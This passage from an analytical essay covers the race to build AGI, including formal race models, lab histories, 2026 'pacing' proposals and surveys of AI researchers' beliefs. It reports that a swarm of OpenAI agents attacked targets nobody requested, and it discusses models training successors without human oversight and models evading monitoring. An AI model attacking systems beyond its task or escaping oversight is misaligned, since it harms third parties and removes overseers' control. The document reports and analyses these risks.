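Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and a month later started Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In a short statement, the founders called superintelligence "within reach" and said they planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety stayed ahead. They said the company would have one goal and one product, so it would face no commercial pressure to release anything sooner. They did not mention rivals. The plan is meant to keep the lab's own risk, a, as low as possible, but it does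 little about the pressure from other labs and adds one more team trying to build superintelligence. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had become less sure about going straight to superintelligence without releasing anything on the way, partly because people need to see powerful AI to take it seriously.

### A model of the race

Two years before OpenAI was founded, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute modelled a race to build the first AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. The winning team succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

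A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All of them choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε:

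- Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains it εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The cut therefore costs it ε/n.

Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. The table takes μ = 1 and e = 1. Its last column shows what happens when each team knows its own capability, or when every team knows everyone's; for these values the two cases give the same risk.

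| Teams | Safety, no information | Risk of disaster, no information | Risk of disaster, with information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 67% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 75% | 80% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 80% | 83% |

Every new team increases the risk here, because each team then has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. Enmity between teams, e, matters just as much. If two teams with no information reduce e from 1 to 0.5, both choose full safety and the risk disappears. A lab founded out of distrust of the existing ones is likely to increase both the number of teams and the enmity between them.

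A founder could fairly object that this model makes all the teams equally willing to cut corners, when a new lab is meant to be more careful. Such a lab can be added to the two-team race as a third team that commits to total safety whatever the others do. With μ and e still at 1 and no information, the careful team wins less than 4 percent of the time because it gives away so much speed. The other two respond to the extra competition by lowering their safety from 0.50 to 0.48. The overall risk barely falls, from 50 percent to 49.9 percent.

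The results depend on μ, which measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. If μ is 5, the spread in capability between teams is five times the most that a team can gain by dropping all its precautions. In that case, when each team knows only its own capability and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. Nobody knows what μ is for AGI. One guess is that it is not very large, because the labs are close to one another in capability.

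Some of the model's other assumptions make its results more pessimistic. Precautions always slow a team down in the model, whereas some real safety techniques have made AI more useful. Training models on human feedback, for instance, began partly as alignment research and helped make ChatGPT possible. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that one team's safety work does nothing for the others, which rules out Amodei's Race to the Top. Finally, they assume that a single winner takes everything, which makes most sense if an intelligence explosion follows the first AGI. If several labs reach AGI within months of each other and no intelligence explosion follows, being first is worth less, so labs have less reason to skip precautions.

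The teams also cannot decide to stop, or to persuade anyone else to.

### Whether there has to be a race

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, thought that worried people had neglected the option of getting others not to build dangerous AI. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that they had dismissed it as hopelessly ambitious after spending years on designing a godlike, perfectly good machine.

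She compares three simple two-player games. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Each player does best by building, whatever the other does. In a "suicide race", everyone loses 10 units if anybody builds, so neither player should build, even if the other does. Her third game combines the two. If anyone builds, there is some chance of doom, and if the players survive, the arms-race payoffs apply.

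Grace works through the third game with a 50 percent chance of doom. Building alone then has an expected value of −1, against 0 if neither player builds. But if the other player builds, building too is worth −6 and holding back is worth −10. So each player should do whatever the other does, and two players who trust each other can both stay out. Working out the same payoffs for other chances of doom gives three ranges:

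- Below 45 percent, each player should build whatever the other does.
- Between 45 and 90 percent, each should copy the other.
- Above 90 percent, neither should build.

This looks bad for Grace's case, because the people who run AI companies mostly put the risk well below 45 percent. Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent would make the game an arms race. But Grace says herself that the payoffs are invented, and the result depends heavily on one of them. A player loses 10 units if a rival wins the race, the same as in doom. If a player instead lost only 2 units when a rival won and gained only 2 by winning, the chance of doom below which a player should build whatever the other side does would drop from 45 percent to about 8 percent. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 20 percent should then hold back if the other side does.

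So people with the same estimate of the danger can disagree about racing because they disagree about how bad a rival's victory would be. Grace thinks many of them exaggerate how bad it would be. She argues that any humans with an obedient superintelligence would have a decent chance of making a good world, whatever country they came from. Her friends replied that a foolish winner might lock in foolish values forever. That's a serious worry, but it also applies if one's own country wins.

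Even a player whose opponent is determined to race may do better by going slowly. In one of Grace's spreadsheet models, the opponent spends nothing on safety, and half of any safety work a player does also helps the opponent. Unsafe AGI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in something mediocre. A player who puts everything into safety is certain to lose the race, but on Grace's figures this is still the best strategy, because making the winner half safe is worth more than an even chance of winning unsafely. Grace doesn't put much trust in the model, but uses it to show that whether to race an opponent who is already racing depends on the numbers.

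She also points out that countries have held back plenty of valuable technologies out of caution, including human cloning, genetic engineering of people, geoengineering and nuclear power. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines for about three decades while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries also came to avoid human cloning with little explicit agreement. These cases show that countries sometimes slow a technology down, but they are weaker evidence about AI, where each intermediate step earns a great deal of money. A country that held back AI could also fall behind in software, science and weapons at the same time, which is not a risk of refusing to clone people.

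### Why safety advocates stayed friendly with the labs

Four months before Grace, Scott Alexander asked the same question and reached the opposite conclusion. He imagined oil companies and environmentalists as one happy "fossil fuel community" who all go to the same parties, and said AI safety worked like this. The people who feared AGI had started the best AI companies or led the investment in them, and they still socialised with the staff.

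He had several reasons for thinking the arrangement was wise. A campaign to shame AI companies would hurt the ones that could be shamed, which in 2022 meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and hand the lead to companies that cared less. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to get superintelligence in 2040, Facebook to get it in 2044 or China to get it in 2048. The labs also paid for safety teams that did good work, and gave those teams access to the newest models. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety, but a campaign might make them see its advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

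Alexander admitted that his dates were made up. If the real choice was between AGI in 2030 and AGI in 2060, he wrote, thirty more years of alignment research might make up for a less careful developer building it first. When he told AI policy experts that an agreement with China would be very hard, they asked whether it would be harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

In her reply, Grace objected to friends of the labs calling it "defection" to push for slower progress. She thought this was backwards, because AI researchers have no moral right to endanger everyone else, and most of them don't want to die either. She also questioned who "we" referred to, since other people could annoy the labs even if the safety community could not risk it.

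Alexander was right that friendliness toward AI labs led to access to them, and that access has since grown. But he compared a careful lab building AGI in 2040 with a careless one building it in 2044, as though the careful lab's work had no effect on when the careless one would succeed. Labs learn from each other, and the history of GPT-3 is the best-documented example.

### What OpenAI did with its lead

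Before founding Anthropic, Amodei co-led the team at OpenAI that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In her book on OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao writes that staff had warned that GPT-2 might be dangerous, and larger models might be more so. She says Amodei argued that OpenAI should therefore scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately. He thought a big enough lead would give OpenAI time to make the model safe before careless competitors had anything similar.

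Some of his colleagues wanted to grow the models gradually, but he insisted on using all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. Researchers then considered a few dozen chips large-scale. In January 2020 OpenAI published a paper on "scaling laws", which describe how performance improves with data, computing power and model size. Four future founders of Anthropic co-wrote it. That June OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to outside developers.

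Competitors soon noticed OpenAI's lead. Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3, and that researchers at Google, Meta and the large Chinese technology companies began asking for more resources too. Most of their bosses held back until ChatGPT came out in November 2022, then committed enormous sums.

Some critics in the safety community conclude that Anthropic's founders sped up AI development while believing they were doing safety work. They say that publishing the method makes no sense if the purpose of a lead is to gain time. They also doubt that others would soon have done the same anyway. Hao shares that doubt and argues that only OpenAI had the mixture of ideology, billionaire backing and fundraising talent to bet so much on scale so early.

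One reply is that someone at Google would very likely have tried building a very large Transformer eventually, since Google had invented that design, which GPT-3 used, and had far more computers. Another is that OpenAI's researchers also used the models to develop training on human feedback, which was why the founders had wanted large models. The critics regard that training as superficial safety work that any company selling a chatbot would have needed. It seems clear that the plan required OpenAI to use its lead to work on safety, and within months the company was selling access. The researchers who had argued for the plan did not control what the company did with the result.

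### The OpenAI board in November 2023

OpenAI had a safeguard against this. A nonprofit board controlled the company, owed its duty to humanity and not to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members voted to remove Altman: Sutskever, the policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. They said that he had not been consistently candid with them and gave little other explanation.

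Altman was back within five days. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the jobs. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Sutskever also signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. According to the letter, the board had told managers that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That was arguably correct under OpenAI's charter, but almost none of its employees accepted it.

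During that weekend the board also discussed a merger with Anthropic, but the talks failed. In the race model, merging is the most useful thing teams can do, since it reduces the number of teams and probably the enmity between them.

The episode is an imperfect test of whether worried insiders can restrain a lab, because the board was not trying to stop a training run. A law firm that OpenAI later hired to investigate found that the board acted because of a breakdown of trust, not concerns about safety or the pace of development. The board might have kept more of the staff on its side if it had explained itself better and had a concrete danger to point to. Still, replacing a chief executive is a much smaller demand than giving up AGI, and the board failed even though it had full formal power to do it. The staff could take their knowledge to a competitor that had the computers to use it. As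 long as such a competitor exists, insiders who refuse to build AGI will mostly just change where it is built.

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. In May 2024 Sutskever resigned from OpenAI, as did Jan Leike, with whom he had co-led its team on aligning superintelligence. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and went to Anthropic. Two years later people were leaving Anthropic for similar reasons. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Joe Benton left in the late summer of 2026, saying that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Another researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned soon afterwards and warned that the companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

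### The labs turn to pacing

By then the labs had started to automate their own research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "pace" automated AI development. They were asking for government action and international coordination, so a single company could not have met their request by slowing down on its own.

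Amodei joined them on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

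Amodei did not think earlier calls for a pause were right. He writes that nobody could have used the extra time well in 2023, because studying those models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI and slow down at the end. It also lets Amodei defend building quickly before 2026 while asking everyone to slow down now. A weakness of this position is that the race to build useful models also created the competitors who make slowing down so difficult.

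His plan has three steps. First, each lab lets independent evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common limits. Third, governments seek agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to letting evaluators in, Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Musk and Hassabis also supported the proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese side dismissed the idea as a Cold War playbook.

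Meanwhile, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic has also begun publishing figures about itself, as it explains in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. One of them, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), is that 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work. This understates the effort because some safety research needs few chips, but the share is still small for a company that exists to be more careful than other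 developers.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next large model from November to January and moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued. Within hours Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Neither company offered to stop. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

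Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every lab to wait 60 to 90 days. Michael Sellitto, who works on policy for the company, says in Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) that without intervention, models might train their successors with no human oversight as early as next year.

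If an intelligence explosion begins, the length of the wait between generations makes a large difference, because it caps the number of generations however fast the machines work. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, which would hardly restrain anyone, while a 60-day wait allows six and a 90-day wait four. The wait doesn't limit how much better each generation can be, and it works only if labs can't use the new model for capabilities research and call it safety work.

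Sceptics often raise that last problem. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic alone draws the line between the two kinds of work, that nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run, and that the delay became news eleven days after the company's shares began trading. The blogger still believes Anthropic delayed something, because its share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

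Amodei's remaining reason not to stop is that authoritarian states must not get there first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* finds this argument weaker than most people assume. Chinese labs are six or seven months behind the American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not save computing power by copying the outputs of American models and adopting methods that American labs have already proved. If the American labs slow down, Chinese labs lose some of that help. Restricting American labs' computing power or their use of AI in research would therefore probably shrink their lead but not eliminate it. Somebody else may well build AGI, but how soon depends partly on how fast the leaders go, which undermines both Alexander's comparison of OpenAI in 2040 with China in 2048 and the first premise of Altman's email.

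A common limit also needs a shared metric. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. A lower loss means a better model. Labs would agree not to go below certain values until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and agreed that labs must avoid self-improvement without human oversight, but doubted that loss could serve as the limit on its own.

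A limit on loss would miss much of a model's ability, because models now gain much of it after pretraining, through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. On an index of general capability they score 127, 142.5 and 149, according to the summary in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. It might also encourage labs to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan would instead combine several checks, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a wait before labs use a new model internally.

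Both companies have now shown their competitors how well their training is going. In the race model, this is dangerous because teams take more risks when they know how they compare. McCandlish gave a related reason for blacking out much of METR's report, saying the details would show others how to go faster. But Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements. A lab can hardly keep to a shared limit if it can't see whether its rivals are keeping to it too.

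## How many AI researchers hold the belief, and whether it moves them

A handful of founders started the frontier labs, but thousands of other people now do the work, and most of them have never said publicly why. The claim that belief in an intelligence explosion drives AI development could mean that the belief is common in the labs, that it affects who goes to work there, or that less of the work would happen without it. Most researchers at a lab could hold the belief but have joined for the salary anyway, or believers could found a lab and then hire mostly people who rarely think about the subject. There is decent evidence that the belief is common in the labs, some that it affects who joins, and very little on how much of the work depends on it.

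### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the closest look at what lab researchers think. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They found seven by searching the academic literature for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through workshops at two machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through recommendations from earlier interviewees and contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, which also paid for the study. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

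Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other risk worse. In 17 interviews, people worried that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. Six interviewees worried that whoever automated research first would gain too much power.

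The interviewees agreed much less about the explosion itself. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth. In a later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) writes that the interviewees accepted self-improvement but disagreed about whether it would be recursive, meaning whether the gains would compound and how soon. Of the 21 who gave a clear view, 12 expected present trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. The 20 who called the risk urgent do not necessarily all believe an explosion will happen, because a person can call a risk urgent while thinking it fairly unlikely.

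Opinions differed sharply between labs and universities. Every participant from a frontier lab reported regular discussions of self-improving AI at work, and some said their leaders encouraged these discussions. Most saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough, for instance in telling a good research idea from a bad one. One doctoral student said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that academics who don't criticise an idea look as though they don't know enough.

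Some interviewees at the labs attributed the divide to experience, saying they had watched sceptics' confident arguments turn out to be false. Others said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs. The more sceptical interviewees pointed out that labs answer to investors, who reward big promises. Lab researchers' beliefs are evidence about the technology if they come from experience, but they are mostly evidence about who works at the labs if believers choose to work there.

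The divide has probably narrowed since 2025. The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, which calls an intelligence explosion possible, has 22 authors, 13 of whom list a university. One of the 13 is Andrew Barto, who shared the Turing Award with Richard Sutton. But people who agree to co-write such a paper are not a random sample, and neither are people who agree to an interview on the subject.

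Field and colleagues also heard that Chinese researchers doubt an explosion and that Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented". This came mainly from one professor in China, who said the companies just want to make money with AI. That was too sweeping even then, because DeepSeek's founder had already named AGI as his company's goal. In September 2025 the head of Alibaba described a superintelligence that improves itself as the ultimate aim. Some interviewees described European researchers, especially those in Germany and Britain, as more sceptical than those in Silicon Valley.

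It is hard to generalise from these 25 people, because Field and colleagues invited 157 others who were not interviewed. If none of the 157 shared the majority's concern, 11 percent of everyone invited would hold it, and if all of them did, 97 percent would. The invitation list also favoured people who had written about self-improving AI or who knew someone who had. Field alone decided which themes to look for in the transcripts, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have found the same ones. For the charts, including one on how serious each person thought the risk was, the team had Anthropic's Claude sort the transcripts into categories.

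The study also covers beliefs rather than motives. Its list of questions begins with what brought each person to their research and what motivates them, but the paper does not report the answers.

### Surveys of thousands

Larger surveys cover AI researchers in general, few of whom work at frontier labs. The best known, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, final version October 2025), reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Some of them rated how likely this argument was to be broadly correct: if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and within five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. The median answer was "even chance"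 (41 to 60 percent), as it had been the year before.

Two other questions asked what would happen once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. These were the median answers:

| Event | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress becomes dramatically faster | 20% | 80% |
| AI becomes vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

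The typical researcher therefore did not expect a sudden explosion but thought one quite possible. Opinion was already divided in 2016, when the first survey in the series was run. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that each of the five possible answers to the question about the intelligence explosion argument drew between 12 and 26 percent of respondents. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the series as support for the possibility of rapidly accelerating growth, so at least one lab treats outside researchers' opinions as evidence.

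These numbers are uncertain. Researchers gave machines an even chance of beating humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2116, although the two are nearly the same thing. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey overrepresented alarmed researchers. Grace and colleagues checked for this and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Such a check works well for traits that one can look up, but how much a person worries about AI usually can't be looked up.

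In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticise the same survey for treating researchers as prophets, and ask about their attitudes instead. In summer 2024 they emailed almost 100,000 people who had posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 replies. Fifty-one percent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 29 percent wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, while four in ten did not.

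People who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to want fast development. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, though only 5 percent did, compared with 1 percent of those who did not think it inevitable. The belief therefore goes with both enthusiasm and fear among ordinary researchers, as it does among the founders, but the fear is much rarer among the researchers. The survey can't show whether the belief or these attitudes came first, and someone who already loves the technology may find it easy to believe that nothing can stop it. The survey also did not define AGI, "inevitable" sets no date, and a person can expect AGI without expecting an intelligence explosion to follow.

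Only about 3 percent of all respondents named existential risk as their main worry. Misinformation, misuse and lost jobs were each named far more often. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* also reports that the figure was about the same in industry and academia, which seems to contradict the divide that Field found, but "industry" here includes everyone from OpenAI to a firm that makes software for hospitals. Most people who think there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe in some future decade still worry more about something closer, so the 3 percent is compatible with the earlier survey, in which between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

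O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Only 23 percent preferred pursuing AGI directly to building systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. If most of the field shared these views, people who joined a company whose stated purpose was AGI were unusual.

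All these answers predate most of the progress described earlier, and a more recent survey shows how quickly such opinions go out of date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts predicted in November and December 2025 how well AI would do on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one batch of the problems soon after the survey closed. The Institute designed the questions to shed light on an intelligence explosion, but they were about things like coding scores, hiring and data centres. No large survey since 2023 seems to have included a direct question about one, so the present share of believers in the field is unknown, though it is probably higher than it was then.

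### What lab employees have signed

The nearest thing to a head count for the labs themselves is the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). Its signatories agreed that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of AI accelerating beyond human understanding or control. The page listed 1,171 signatories at first and 1,324 by the time Simon Willison described the letter on his blog.

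Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, passes on an early count by company, which uses LinkedIn for the number of staff:

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 4 percent of all employees signed the open letter. The share who take an explosion seriously is surely higher, because the employee totals include lawyers and sales staff and many people never sign open letters. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among them. But the letter describes runaway acceleration only as a risk, so someone who puts the chance at 5 percent could honestly sign it.

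Some signatories went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and that no actor is willing to stop alone. Gao believes in the explosion, fears it and works at one of the companies in the race. The comment explains why Gao wants everyone to slow down together, but not why Gao took the job.

### Who joins the labs, and for what

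Sam Altman has said that the belief helped him choose people. *Sam Altman says he 'stalked' his OpenAI cofounder* (Dyos, 2025) quotes him telling Bloomberg that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort, and that working on AGI could ruin a career. He also said that OpenAI's recruiting pitch was to come and build AGI, an idea so heretical that it filtered out 99 percent of the world and left only talented, original thinkers.

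This is a founder's flattering recollection, ten years later, of his first hires. But it fits what Shane Legg told TIME about testing DeepMind's job applicants on the same subject, and it makes sense. If most researchers think a goal is ridiculous, the people who apply to work on it will mostly be those who disagree. They don't necessarily expect an intelligence explosion, though, because some may just like hard problems and not care what their colleagues think. This selection also weakens as more researchers take the goal seriously. By 2024 half of AI researchers called AGI inevitable, so an offer to build it would no longer scare many of them away.

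OpenAI's early recruits gave up money to join, though at their pay it was hardly a sacrifice. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, paid Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, and he told the *New York Times* that he had turned down offers several times as large. His co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told *Wired* that he had refused "borderline crazy" offers of two or three times his market value. Something other than salary drew them to OpenAI, perhaps belief in AGI, the freedom to publish or the company of good colleagues.

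More recent evidence on pay comes from Meta's recruitment of a superintelligence team in 2025. That June, Altman said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted, but within weeks several of his researchers moved to Meta. One was Shengjia Zhao, who became a chief scientist there and later signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Moves like these show that money affects which lab a researcher works for. They are much weaker evidence about why the researcher works on AI, since all the bidders wanted the same work.

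Curiosity may be the most underrated motive for AI research, perhaps because it makes a poor public justification. The *New Yorker* reported that at a 2015 meeting in London, Nick Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton why he continued his research when he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He did not yet expect AGI soon, so belief in an imminent intelligence explosion can't have kept him at work.

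Concern about safety also leads some people to join AI companies. Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign the July letter and about five times as likely as Google's. The most obvious explanation is that worried people prefer Anthropic, which advertises its caution to recruits, but its employees may also have found it easier to sign because its chief executive and several co-founders did.

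Field writes that believers leave academia for enormous salaries, huge research budgets and "moonshot thinking". A good salary also attracts people with no particular belief about an intelligence explosion, so even one person's motives are hard to separate.

Who joins a lab can make a large difference to what its staff believe. Suppose one AI researcher in five expects an intelligence explosion, and that these people are three times as likely as the others to join a frontier lab. Then 43 percent of the lab's researchers will be believers, even if nobody has changed their mind. The share would be the same if believers were no more likely to join but 29 percent of the doubters changed their minds after they arrived. Telling the two explanations apart would require asking researchers what they believe before they join and again a few years later, which nobody seems to have done.

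Even perfect data on who joins AI labs would not show how much AI development depends on the belief. If a lab has plenty of able applicants for each post, losing the believers would mostly change who gets the job. Today the pay is high and the subject respectable, so most believers could probably be replaced, at least outside a small group of top researchers. Replacing them would have been harder in 2015, when OpenAI opened with fewer than a dozen researchers and engineers. If Altman is right about how few people would discuss AGI then, OpenAI would have struggled to find others as good. Any effect the belief has had on AI development through recruitment was therefore probably strongest in those early years, when fewer researchers held it.

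### The belief as religion, ideology and culture

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Hugo de Garis with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He also did fieldwork at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked. He found that both sets of texts describe a present world that is corrupt or inadequate and will soon end, and a perfect one in which the faithful will receive new and better bodies. In Moravec and Kurzweil, these bodies are machines that hold human minds.

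Geraci thought the promise of immortality was also useful to those who made it, because it brought their field prestige and let them ask for more money. If so, a researcher might benefit from the belief without holding it very firmly. The main weakness of Geraci's comparison with religion is that a resemblance doesn't show where an idea came from, let alone that it is false. I. J. Good's argument about machines designing machines includes nothing like heaven. The pattern also fits optimists like Kurzweil better than it fits Yudkowsky, since nobody is saved in the apocalypse he later predicted.

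In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the stronger claim that ideology drives the race to build AGI. Their acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the long-term future should be a key moral priority. They trace these movements back to the eugenics of the early twentieth century through the writings of leading members and through shared institutions and donors. They conclude that the movements made AGI seem a worthy goal. They say engineers should instead build systems with a well-defined purpose, because nobody can properly test a machine meant to do everything.

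The history of DeepMind and OpenAI gives this some support, since the same few donors, conferences and mailing lists keep turning up. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, writing for a transhumanist institute, had already attacked the bundle as a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. The conspiracy charge seems unfair to a paper that cites public writings. But the bundle includes both people who founded AGI companies and people who want to shut them down, so membership can't explain why somebody builds AI. Tracing ideas among leaders also doesn't show what motivates the staff. Probably only a small part of the 51 percent who call AGI inevitable belong to any of the seven movements.

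In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues study four everyday activities: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities hold together a community whose moral convictions and claims to knowledge support each other, and whose members then spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. This comes closest to showing how the belief might get someone a job. A student might read a forum, take career advice from people who share its outlook, win a prize and end up at a lab. But the study doesn't include a comparison with similar students who never saw the forum, many of whom may have ended up at the same labs. It also concerns safety work, whereas most technical staff at the labs work on capabilities. A close community may still be right about AI, although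 its members will find it harder to notice if they are wrong.

The belief may also affect people who don't hold it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divide participants in the debate into "transformationalists", who think AGI will remake society, and sceptics. They argue that the two groups' disagreement has less to do with technical knowledge than with assumptions about how technology develops over long periods. They add that believing in the transformation creates pressure to build AGI first. A sceptical executive can feel that pressure too, if rivals and investors are betting on an explosion and the executive can't be certain they are wrong. A few believers in influential positions could then lead thousands of other people to work on AGI, and a survey of those people's beliefs would miss most of the effect.

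## The argument that building AGI would probably kill everyone, and the builders' replies

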